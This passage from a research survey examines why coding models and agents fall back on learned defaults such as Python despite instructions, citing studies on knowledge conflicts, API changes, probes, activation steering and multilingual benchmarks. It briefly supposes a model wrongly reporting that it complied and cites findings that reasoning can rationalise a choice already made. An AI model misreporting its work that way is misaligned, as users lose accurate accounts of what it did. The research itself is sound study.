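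Du and colleagues tested their scores on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. They used 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real names and 50 invented ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open-ended, and for 61 when it was yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size. Across names, susceptibility fell as the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity mainly lowered the maximum susceptibility, since unfamiliar names ranged from low to high but very familiar ones were never highly susceptible.

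Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. Choosing a language is more like answering an open question, so emphatic wording in a tool instruction may have less effect than its author hopes.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) makes it possible to estimate override strength itself. The prompt redefined "letter" to mean "mouse", and the model had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The redefinition raised the probability of "letter" from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of "mouse" from 18 to 2 percent. If the 0 is a rounded figure below half a percent, the odds of "letter" rose by a factor of at least 280. A strength in the hundreds therefore seems realistic for a short, unambiguous instruction about a single word. The experiment doesn't show whether an instruction to use Dune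 is as strong after 30 steps of other work.

### Later models and direct contradictions

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest contest models. On six tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell with size and then recovered somewhat, though on some of these the largest model was still no better than the smallest. On Redefine, accuracy kept falling. One worked example in the prompt stopped that decline, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by only about 6 more percentage points.

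By 2026, leading models almost always followed a prompt that plainly contradicted what they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and put one sentence stating a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98 percent of the time.

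The results changed in a second version, where the model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the false sentence, which came with the words "New source disagrees." Claude followed the false sentence 85 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84 percent. Both resisted more on well-known subjects. Claude's rate was 72 percent for the most popular third of the questions and 95 percent for the least popular third. Gemini's rate hardly changed, while DeepSeek V3's fell to 53 percent. Telling the commercial models in a single message that they had previously given the answer had a much smaller effect than placing the answer in the conversation as their own turn.

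A coding agent is often in the second situation, because the harness keeps its earlier code and commands in the prompt. If a user corrects the agent after it has written `count.py`, the prompt already contains the agent's own Python. The experiment suggests that the correction would be somewhat less effective than the same words at the start, though a factual answer and a half-finished program may not influence the model equally.

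Explicit instructions about which source to use had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave five models false sentences with one of two instructions. Told to use only the document, all five followed the false sentences almost every time. Told to use their own knowledge and not the document, GPT-5.5 followed them 6 percent of the time, Claude 8 percent and Gemini 12 percent. The two open-weight models followed them more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3 71 percent. The false sentences were the same for all models in both conditions, so these differences come from how well each model followed the instruction.

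### When a library has changed

Code generation creates a more practical conflict, because the functions a library offers programmers (its application programming interface, or API) can change after a model's training ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write correct code when the prompt describes a change they could not have learned about.

The researchers collected changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries, using versions released after December 2023. GPT-5 mini extracted and classified the changes. The researchers added the official documentation for each, and two of them checked every entry. The final set has 270 changes: 45 deprecated or removed functions with a recommended replacement, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, accounts for 118 of them.

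The eleven models were three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (which reasons before answering) and GPT-4o mini. All date from before the changes or have a training cut-off before them, which makes them old by now. Each model had to write a short example for every change under four prompt conditions:

1. a short description of the update
2. the description plus the API documentation
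3. the same material plus an instruction to reason step by step
4. all of this plus a self-reflection instruction, which told the model to check its code and rewrite it if a check failed

The researchers scored two things. The adoption rate is the share of examples that at least partly used the updated API, as judged by GPT-5 mini, whose verdicts matched human ones in 91.4 percent of a sample of 1,000. The executable rate is the share of those adopted examples that ran without error in the exact library version that introduced the change. Averaged over the eleven models, the results were:

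| Kind of change | Adopted: description only | Adopted: with documentation | Adopted: with reasoning and self-reflection | Ran: description only | Ran: with documentation | Ran: with reasoning and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 59% | 95% | 99% | 46% | 77% | 79% |
| Modified function | 77% | 87% | 88% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| New function | 88% | 97% | 98% | 38% | 64% | 75% |

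Across all three kinds of change, documentation raised adoption from 75 to 93 percent and the executable rate from 43 to 66 percent. For deprecated functions, the description alone already recommended a replacement, but CodeLlama-13B adopted it in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent when it also had the documentation. Naming a tool may therefore be much less effective than also showing how it works, at least for models of this age.

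The models had the most trouble with modified functions. When one parameter changes, the function keeps its familiar name, and the models often wrote the call as they had learned it. In 43 percent of the cases where they did not adopt a modification, they failed to apply a changed parameter, which was the most common reason.

#### What self-reflection added

The self-reflection instruction listed specific checks, such as whether the deprecated function was absent and whether the code used invented arguments. Together with step-by-step reasoning, it raised the average executable rate from 66 to about 74 percent, which the paper reports as an 11 percent improvement relative to the starting rate. Reasoning alone contributed little, and neither technique raised adoption much, which was already high.

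A few models account for most of the gain from self-reflection. On modified functions, nearly half of the gain came from CodeLlama-13B, whose executable rate rose from 14 to 64 percent. On new functions, almost 90 percent of it came from the four DeepSeek-R1 models, while the other seven improved by about 2 percentage points on average. Self-reflection seems to mainly help models that make many careless errors. A coding agent can also run its code and read the error message, which is a better check than rereading the code.

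#### What kinds of failure remained

Ashik and colleagues again used GPT-5 mini to classify the failures that remained under the fourth condition. Of 2,970 examples, 195 did not adopt the update and 781 adopted it but failed to run. About half of the 781 failed because they used the requested API incorrectly, which made this problem about twice as common as failure to adopt the update.

Of the 195, 42 percent ignored the update altogether, 16 percent used only the old API, and 12 percent mixed old and new. In one case, GPT-4o mini was told to use a new NumPy function called `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. This closely resembles running `npm install` after being told to use pnpm.

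Of the 781, 27 percent had wrong parameters, 16 percent relied on behaviour the function does not have, and 48 percent failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as a syntax error.

The paper concludes that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt describes the update. This is true, but the clearest cases, in which the model used only the old API, were rare under the fullest prompt, at about 1 percent of all 2,970 examples. Even if learned patterns caused every failure to adopt the update, the share would be under 7 percent, although old habits may also explain some wrong parameters in examples that did adopt it. The study did not test the models without the update description, so it can't show how often each would have used the updated API anyway. The paper reports that 27 of the 45 deprecation cases involve APIs from before December 2023, which suggests that the models already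 knew some of the replacements. The next section covers Bae and colleagues' study of deprecated functions, which examines a similar conflict through the model's internals.

### When the habit is one of style

Learned conventions can also affect how a model judges code. Kotzbauer, in *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs*, assembled 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets from 16 families of idiom. In each pair, the conventional version ran at least 5 percent slower than the other. Ten models from five providers had to choose the faster snippet and give their confidence.

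The best model chose correctly 79 percent of the time. Every model scored near zero on at least one family while expressing high confidence, but the families differed from model to model. This suggests that each model has its own style preferences and mistakes the preferred form for the faster one. If the snippets were simply hard to compare, the models would probably hesitate and fail on the same families.

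Kotzbauer contrasts the models' scores with the 92 percent reached by a simple statistical classifier that used 16 syntactic features. This comparison favors the classifier because the conventional version is always slower in this benchmark, so a rule that picks the less conventional snippet would be right every time. The models had no way to know that. Each family also has fewer than six pairs on average, so a near-zero score can be based on only a few questions.

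No instruction in this experiment told the models to avoid a convention, so it doesn't measure disobedience. It is more relevant to requests that state a goal and leave the means open. A model asked for the fastest version could write the conventional one and mistakenly report that it had complied. A user who already knows which version is faster would do better to name it.

### Do larger and reasoning models follow the prompt more?

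The early experiments suggested that larger models would become harder to instruct, and later work still gives some support for this when the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that stated a false fact and then asked about it. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 over all kinds of fact.

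Several of the small models could not name the author of a single book in the test without help, which explains part of this correlation. They followed the prompt when it named the wrong author because they had no memorized answer to give instead. The same problem would affect a comparison of tool instructions, since a small model with a weak preference for Python might use OCaml more readily but write it much worse.

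On tasks where a model is told to do something, larger models have often complied more. With documentation in the prompt, the smallest DeepSeek-Coder adopted 72 percent of the modified functions, the middle one 82 percent and the largest 91 percent. PaLM's recovery on Memo Trap fits this pattern. Greater size seems to strengthen both the prior and the ability to follow an instruction. In small and medium-sized models without much instruction training, the stronger prior could override the prompt. In the leading models of 2026, a direct and simple statement in the prompt nearly always overrides the prior.

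The effect of model size is hard to isolate because post-training can make two models of equal size respond very differently to the same prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. In the Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the rate of memorized answers by 13 percentage points. In the Ministral-3 family, it raised the rate by 21 points for the ordinary chat versions and lowered it by 5 points for the reasoning versions.

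There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied how long three models reasoned before answering the contest tasks. On Redefine, longer reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4 and made little difference to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On Resisting Correction, it helped all three. Longer reasoning didn't make these models fall back on familiar patterns, but a model can reason about the wrong thing. In the API study, the DeepSeek-R1 models adopted new functions about as often as the other models, but before self-reflection, the code ran in fewer than half of the examples where they did so.

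### Why results differ from task to task

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the form of the question alone could change the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points, which was the gap in Qwen3-14B between a plain question and a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Distance from an instruction can evidently make a model more or less likely to follow it. When the researchers placed about 128 tokens of unrelated text between the false fact and the question, one Pythia model followed the false fact 93 percent of the time instead of 29, while some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models followed it much less.

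The effect of a conflict between the prompt and what a model learned also depends on what the task requires. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models on the same conflicts in different tasks. When a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, a contradiction had little effect. When it had to answer from the passage in its own way, accuracy fell in every model, even though the prompt told it to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its training implausibly than when the passage agreed with it.

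GPT-5.2 also had difficulty with the opposite instruction, to answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, but only 34 percent when the passage made a plausible case for another answer. GPT-5.5 did far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where the distraction was a single bare sentence. The newer model may be better at this, but a full passage with supporting detail is also harder to ignore. Both models can follow such instructions in easier conditions.

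The distinction between copying and composing also applies to tools. An agent told to run `dune build` can copy the command from the prompt, while one told to write the program in OCaml has to produce hundreds of tokens that the prompt does not contain, and its prior influences each of them. The first instruction should therefore succeed more often, and a context file that lists exact commands should work better than one that only names a preferred tool. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating the passage increased a model's reliance on it at least as effectively as adding an explanation, which gives some support to stating an important rule more than once.

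### Believing a statement and obeying an order

Believing a prompt that contradicts a learned fact is different from obeying an instruction to use a tool. A model can accept that a project uses OCaml and still write Python, or write OCaml while rating Python as the better choice.

It can also be good for a model to resist a stated fact. If a web page in the prompt gives the wrong capital of Poland, a good model should not accept it. Developers have reason to train models to reject false or malicious text, and this would raise the memorization ratio without making models less likely to use Dune. In the experiment with two instructions, GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every false sentence by default and ignored nearly every one when told to, which shows how separate a model's acceptance of stated facts can be from its obedience to instructions.

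A prompt about an API change both states a fact, that a function has changed, and tells the model to use the new version. The fact gives a reason for the instruction, since the old call may no longer work. "Use OCaml" includes no such reason unless the user adds one, such as that the server has no Python. An easy way to test whether adding a reason improves compliance is to compare the instruction alone with the same instruction plus an explanation. A later section covers trials of context files, which test standing instructions of this kind in working agents.

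The two conflicts also differ in what happens after a mistake. When an agent calls a function that the library has removed, the program fails and the error message often names the replacement, so the agent can try again with new evidence against what it learned in training. When an agent writes `count.py` instead of the OCaml program it was asked for, the script runs and prints the right number. The agent gets no sign of the mistake unless the harness or a test checks the language.

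## What happens inside the model during such a conflict

When an agent told to use OCaml writes `count.py` instead, the file doesn't show whether the instruction had no effect or nearly changed the choice. Researchers can look for the answer inside the model if its weights are public. The model processes text in a stack of layers, often around 30. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer modifies. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

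### Reading and changing a hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a hidden state, such as whether the model is about to answer from memory or from the prompt. Its formula is:

P(memory | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50 percent and a total of 3 gives about 95 percent. The experimenter fits w and b to hidden states with known labels, then measures accuracy on new ones. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information about the label, but not that later layers use it.

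Activation steering tests for influence by changing the hidden state while the model runs. To steer a model toward OCaml, an experimenter could average the hidden states over prompts that ask for OCaml, do the same for Python, and subtract:

v = mean h (OCaml prompts) − mean h (Python prompts)

During generation, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then answers a neutral request in OCaml, the direction v can influence the choice of language. But the model may not use v when it chooses a language without this intervention, since a large enough α could change the choice through a different mechanism.

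### Functions that the prompt declares removed

Bae and colleagues applied both methods to code in *That's Deprecated!*. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems from two public benchmarks, and listed the functions and operators in each solution. Then they posed the same problem again, preceded by a false claim about a function or operator the model had used. The claim was either that Python had removed the function or operator, or that Python had replaced the function with an identical one with `new_` in front of its name.

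The models mostly kept using what they had used before:

| Statement in the prompt | 1B kept the old one | 3B kept it | 8B kept it | 8B complied | 8B complied with working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 95% | 84% | 83% | 17% | 14% |
| Function replaced | 83% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| Operator removed | 95% | 92% | 89% | 11% | 7% |

In the "replaced" row, another 14 percent of the 8B model's programs used both functions and 8 percent used neither. Naming a replacement made this model comply more often, but the share of programs that both complied and worked stayed at 14 percent, even though the replacement behaved exactly like the original.

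The paper concludes that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, but its code results show the opposite, since the 8B model kept the old function or operator least often. The conclusion comes from the paper's factual questions, where the results depended heavily on how well the model knew the subject. A plain false statement led the 8B model to give the wrong capital city in 0.5 percent of cases and the wrong Olympic champion in 77 percent.

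These statements were false, so a model that kept calling `len` was arguably right, unlike one that ignores a request for OCaml. Some operators are also hard to avoid, so using them may reflect limited skill as well as preference. The models are small and old, while leading models of 2026 follow nearly every plain false statement about a fact.

#### What the probes found

Within a single domain, the probes were highly accurate, reaching 100 percent on code in many layers of all three models. Bae and colleagues describe the probe as detecting whether a response relies on memory or on the prompt. But their code dataset had 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise statements that something had been removed.

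A harder test trains the probe on the questions about capitals and champions and then applies it to code. In the 8B model, accuracy peaked at 80.65 percent, at layer 20. Nearby layers reached 56 to 73 percent, and most others stayed at about 50. Many scored exactly 50.00 percent, which is what a probe gets on a balanced dataset if it gives every example the same label. In the 3B model, accuracy at one layer was 28 percent, well below the 50 percent expected by chance, so the probe had picked up a real signal there, but it was reversed for code.

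The 80.65 percent is also the highest score across 32 layers, and a more flexible probe with an extra layer of its own scored 50 percent at that layer. The result is some evidence that the 8B model represents conflicts about facts and about code in a similar way, but the probe is far from a general conflict detector.

#### What steering changed

To steer the model, Bae and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary prompts from the average for conflicting ones, and kept only the part along the probe's direction. They then added or subtracted the result to try to push the model toward its memory or toward the prompt.

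The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6 percent over a random baseline. In the results, 12.6 percent is the overall share of responses that switched when a probe trained on factual questions steered the 8B model's code. The table gives no figure for random steering, so the improvement over it may be smaller. Steering toward the old function worked in 25 percent of the cases where the model wasn't already using it, but steering toward the prompt worked in only 9 percent. The 9 percent may be too high, because a response counted as following a removal statement if the function was absent, even if the program didn't work.

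### Choosing between memory and the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a much stronger effect by searching for a direction that changes the answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and a question about it, with an instruction either to ignore the statement or to answer only from it. After extra training on this task, the model answered correctly under both instructions for 95 percent of the statement and question pairs.

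The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer appeared only around layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer. This fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that their models clearly favoured the remembered or the stated answer only in the second half of their layers.

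At layer 16, Minder and colleagues trained a single direction u, of length 1, to carry this choice. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the hidden state's value along u by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Setting c = 6 should make the model answer from the prompt, and c = −6 from memory. The model answered correctly under both settings for 83 percent of the pairs. In the ordinary chat version, which had no extra training on the task, the same direction reached 73 percent and worked better than written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Llama versions that did better at the task tended to have hidden states that differed more along u between the two instructions (a correlation of 0.908).

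Changing one number reversed the answer, which is better evidence of a cause than a probe's accuracy. But the change worked best when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and a request for an OCaml program doesn't contain the program. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction also affects instruction following in general. One could test this by setting c = 6 and counting how often the model follows a request to use OCaml.

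#### Attention heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They identified "memory heads", which recall a learned fact, and "context heads", which retrieve the one in the prompt. They asked eight older models about capital cities after giving them a false statement. Switching off selected heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and switching off others raised the average share of prompt-based answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

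The roles of these heads depended on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads of Gemma-2b by their effect when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph made the same false claim, two of the top four had the opposite effect. With the paragraph in the prompt, switching off three heads raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

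A fixed set of attention heads is therefore unlikely to explain why an agent falls back on Python. An agent's prompt grows from a short request into a long log of files and error messages, and a head that supports the instruction at step 1 may work against it at step 30.

### Directions for languages and libraries

The closest study to this report's question is Rahman, Guha and Menon's *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026). They built steering vectors for five pairs of alternatives in CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The pairs included Python versus C++ and NumPy versus CuPy, a similar library that runs on graphics processors. Without steering, the models mostly chose Python and NumPy when the prompt named neither option.

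Steering shifted these choices substantially in all three models. When the researchers asked for one option in the prompt while steering toward the other, the models often used the one they were steered toward. Steering worked best toward common choices such as Python and NumPy, and less well toward rarer ones such as CuPy and Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. The formula for override strength predicts this pattern if every vector multiplies the odds of its target by a similar factor, because a rare tool starts from lower odds.

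Poor steering vectors could also explain the difference. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that changing only the hidden states used to build a vector can greatly change how well it works. A model that has seen little CuPy may represent it less clearly, which would produce a weaker vector even if the model only mildly preferred NumPy.

The study shows that artificially steering a model toward Python can override a written request, but it doesn't show that a similar internal push causes ordinary requests to fail. Testing this would require collecting failures without steering, checking whether the hidden states already leaned toward Python, and seeing whether removing that lean made the model comply. The scoring was also based only on which language or library the output used, not on whether the code worked. In one test, strong steering made the output repetitive or incomplete.

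### Does the model work in Python internally?

Research on how models represent several programming languages doesn't support the idea that a model works out every program in Python and translates it at the end. If models worked that way, an instruction to avoid Python would work against their normal method.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they translated code among seven languages. The study used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if it were the last layer's. English words were the most prominent, followed by keywords of the output language and then of others such as C++ and C#. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, its middle layers produced words like "range" and "until", which are keywords in neither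 language. Python's hidden states were among the least similar to those of other languages for equivalent programs.

They then looked for neurons specific to each language. In Llama, switching off a language's neurons mostly harmed that language, but the method failed to isolate neurons for Java and C#. In CodeLlama, it worked well only for English. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also describes the method as unreliable for programming languages, so there is no obvious set of Python neurons to switch off.

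Program length may have distorted some comparisons of hidden states. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) point out that solutions to the same kind of problem averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. After correcting for length, they found no single language at the centre of the three models they studied. Python and Ruby were the most useful intermediate languages for matching English descriptions to code, but not for matching code between languages. This fits the possibility that the Python default comes from training text in which Python follows English.

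*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from newer and larger models: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers started from a prompt that named neither a task nor a language, then added a vector for each. The task vector came only from prompts in other languages, and the language vector came only from prompts about other tasks. The models often wrote a program that did the right task in the right language and passed six tests.

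These models therefore seem to represent what a program should do separately from the language it is written in. If so, a model that fails in OCaml may still have the right algorithm, without needing to work it out in Python first. The evidence comes from only the three best performers of 26 models screened, on a few small tasks they could already solve. Christensen and colleagues excluded Python as a target because every tested model defaulted to it, which would have inflated the success rate.

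### From single answers to tool calls

An agent also chooses among the tools its harness offers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, the researchers took the hidden states just before the model named a tool and averaged them over two or three requests. They then steered the models with the differences between these averages. With 15 invented tools, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs. In stored customer-service conversations, it switched 31 to 43 percent of calls.

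At the last layer, steering did little more than raise the score of the tool name's first token, so it couldn't switch from `get_weather` to `get_news`, which start with the same token. A vector that only raised the name's score worked at least as well there. In the middle layers of the three models examined closely, the steering vector worked better than that vector, so it must capture part of the choice that the model makes before selecting a name.

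In the same study, a probe reading the models' hidden states predicted which tool a request needed, but a separate program that saw only the request did about as well. The signal in the hidden states may therefore reflect the request's topic more than the model's choice. Replacing the models' tool choices with the probe's in 20 live airline tasks changed success rates by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

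The agent's own explanation may not reveal the cause either. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a model had written any reasoning, its hidden states strongly predicted whether it would call a tool. When steering reversed the decision, the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. Likewise, an agent that writes that Python is simpler for a log-counting script could be justifying a choice it had already made.

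## How well models write rare languages

An agent that tries to follow a request for OCaml may still finish in Python if it can't get its OCaml code to compile. How often this happens depends partly on how much worse models are at writing rare languages than common ones.

### The same problems in different languages

The fairest comparison gives a model the same problems in every language. An early benchmark of this kind, MultiPL-E (Cassano, Gouwar et al., 2023), translates two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and the tests that check the answers into 18 other languages.

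Translating the tests is laborious. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-LCB* that one line of Python test code can become many lines of Java, and that each new language needs its own translation. The exercises are also several years old, so newer models may have seen them in training. The best models solve nearly all of them.

Multi-LCB takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that keeps adding new tasks from programming contests. Each test consists only of the text a program reads and the text it should print, so the same test works in any language. Ivanova and colleagues ran 24 public models in 12 languages on problems from February to May 2025, chosen to be newer than the models' training data. Each score is the percentage of problems solved on the first try, averaged over ten runs:

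| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Kotlin | Go | Rust | C# | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 67.7 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 17.3 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 |
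| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 27.0 | 21.8 |

The 24 models scored highest in Python, averaging 48 percent, followed by Java and C++ at about 44 percent. They scored lowest in Scala, at under 29 percent. Individual models differ more than these averages suggest. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B were almost equally good at Python but 60 points apart in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues say the Nemotron model was not explicitly trained in multiple languages. A high Python score is therefore a poor guide to skill in other languages, which depends heavily on what the developer chooses to train.

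GPT-OSS-120B scored within about five points of its Python result in every language except C# and Scala. Its lower scores in those two may be due more to the test setup than to the languages. The appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and Mono, an old C# compiler, and old compilers reject some newer syntax. With ten tries at each problem, the model solved 84 percent in both C# and Scala, compared with 87 percent in Python. A coding agent can compile its program and try again, so its gap from Python in these languages would probably be much smaller than the gap in first-try scores.

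Other low scores also seem to have little to do with the language itself. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8 percent of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3 percent in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with added type checks. The benchmark runs JavaScript in Node.js and TypeScript in Deno, which differ in how a program reads its input. A program that reads its input incorrectly fails every test, even if the rest of its code is correct.

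### Erlang, Racket and less common frameworks

All 12 languages in Multi-LCB are popular. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* covers two that aren't: Erlang, a language for systems that handle many tasks at once, and Racket, a descendant of Lisp. GitHub has about 1,200 Erlang repositories with more than 100 stars and 450 such Racket repositories, compared with 185,000 for Python. The researchers took 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises and an automatic judge, and had five models solve each one in nine languages. These are the percentages that the judge accepted on the first try:

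| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 24.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 1.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.0 | 45.5 | 39.2 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37.0 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.3 |

The best model's scores dropped far more in Erlang and Racket than they varied among the popular languages. The drop was larger on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89 percent of the easy problems and 59 percent of the hard ones in Python, but 49 percent and 5 percent in Erlang.

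The paper concludes that a language's popularity predicts success better than a model's ability does. This holds for Erlang and Racket but not for languages between them and the most popular ones, since DeepSeek-V3 did better in Rust than any other model did in Python. Popularity also doesn't explain why four of the five models did better in Racket than in Erlang, which has more public code. A score of exactly zero on thousands of problems, many of them easy, could mean that a model broke one of the judge's formatting rules every time.

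Another problem with the setup is that its scores probably understate the models' skill in every language. In Erlang, 2,824 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3,011 programs failed to compile, which the paper presents as typical of rare languages. But the same model had 744 compile errors in C++ and 739 in Java, and 726 runtime errors in Python and 781 in JavaScript. The similar counts across these four popular languages suggest a shared cause, such as function names that don't match the ones the judge calls.

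Memorized solutions may also widen the gap. Many LeetCode problems have public solutions, probably far more in Python than in Racket, so a model can sometimes recall a Python answer but has to work out the Racket one. Multi-LCB largely avoids this by using newer problems, but it doesn't cover rare languages.

#### How low skill can look like a preference

Suppose an agent has no preference for Python but gives up on any language after three failed attempts. If each attempt failed independently at DeepSeek-V3's rate, which is 79.2 percent for Racket and 20.2 percent for Python, the agent would give up on Racket in about 50 percent of tasks and on Python in under 1 percent.

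Real attempts aren't independent. A model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, which makes giving up more common. Compiler messages have the opposite effect because they help the model correct its mistakes. The calculation still shows that a large skill gap could cause many switches to Python without any learned preference.

#### Complete applications

The researchers also tested three coding assistants on building whole applications. Cursor and CodeBuddy ran Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot ran GPT-5. Each assistant did 17 tasks, such as building a cinema ticket booking system, once with each of six stacks (combinations of frameworks for the different parts of an application). The prompt named the stack, and after that the experimenter only pasted error messages back into the chat until the application worked or the attempts ran out.

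The assistants completed most tasks with Django, React with Express, and Vue with Spring Boot, often within three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or SolidJS and Actix, many tasks took more than five attempts or were never completed. FastAPI is a Python framework, so a common language doesn't guarantee good results. Svelte and FastAPI each have about as many GitHub stars as Django, but they are newer and probably appear less often in training text, especially together.

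A separate set of tasks compared common, less common and niche technologies for the same job, such as a chatbot or a distributed database. The common choices typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones such as Haskell and Clojure often needed five to ten. Coding agents now run these rounds themselves, and each round gives them another chance to switch to a more familiar technology.

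The paper also states that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where Go or Rust suited the task better, but it doesn't report how often this happened. The prompts had already named the technology, so the statement may describe which languages the models succeeded in more than which ones they chose.

### Work in real repositories

Among widely used languages, the gap had nearly closed by late 2026 for fixing reported bugs in existing repositories, a common kind of work. SWE-bench Multilingual tests this with 300 tasks from 42 repositories. In each task, an agent receives a real GitHub issue and has to fix it without breaking anything else. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) lists the benchmark's nine languages as C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

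Claude Fable 5.2 solved 96.6 percent of these tasks in November 2026, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published scores. A perfect score in Python would be only 3.4 points higher. The gap with Python was probably larger a few months earlier. The same leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 89.5 percent in July, while Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists it at 97.0 percent on a similar Python benchmark. The two scores come from different test setups as well as different tasks, so language may not account for the whole 7.5-point difference.

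Models no longer consistently score highest in Python. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 93 percent of the Rust tasks, 86 percent of the Java tasks, 78 percent of the Python tasks and 62 percent of the Go tasks. Eight of the eleven models had their best score, or tied for it, in Rust, and all eleven had their worst in Go.

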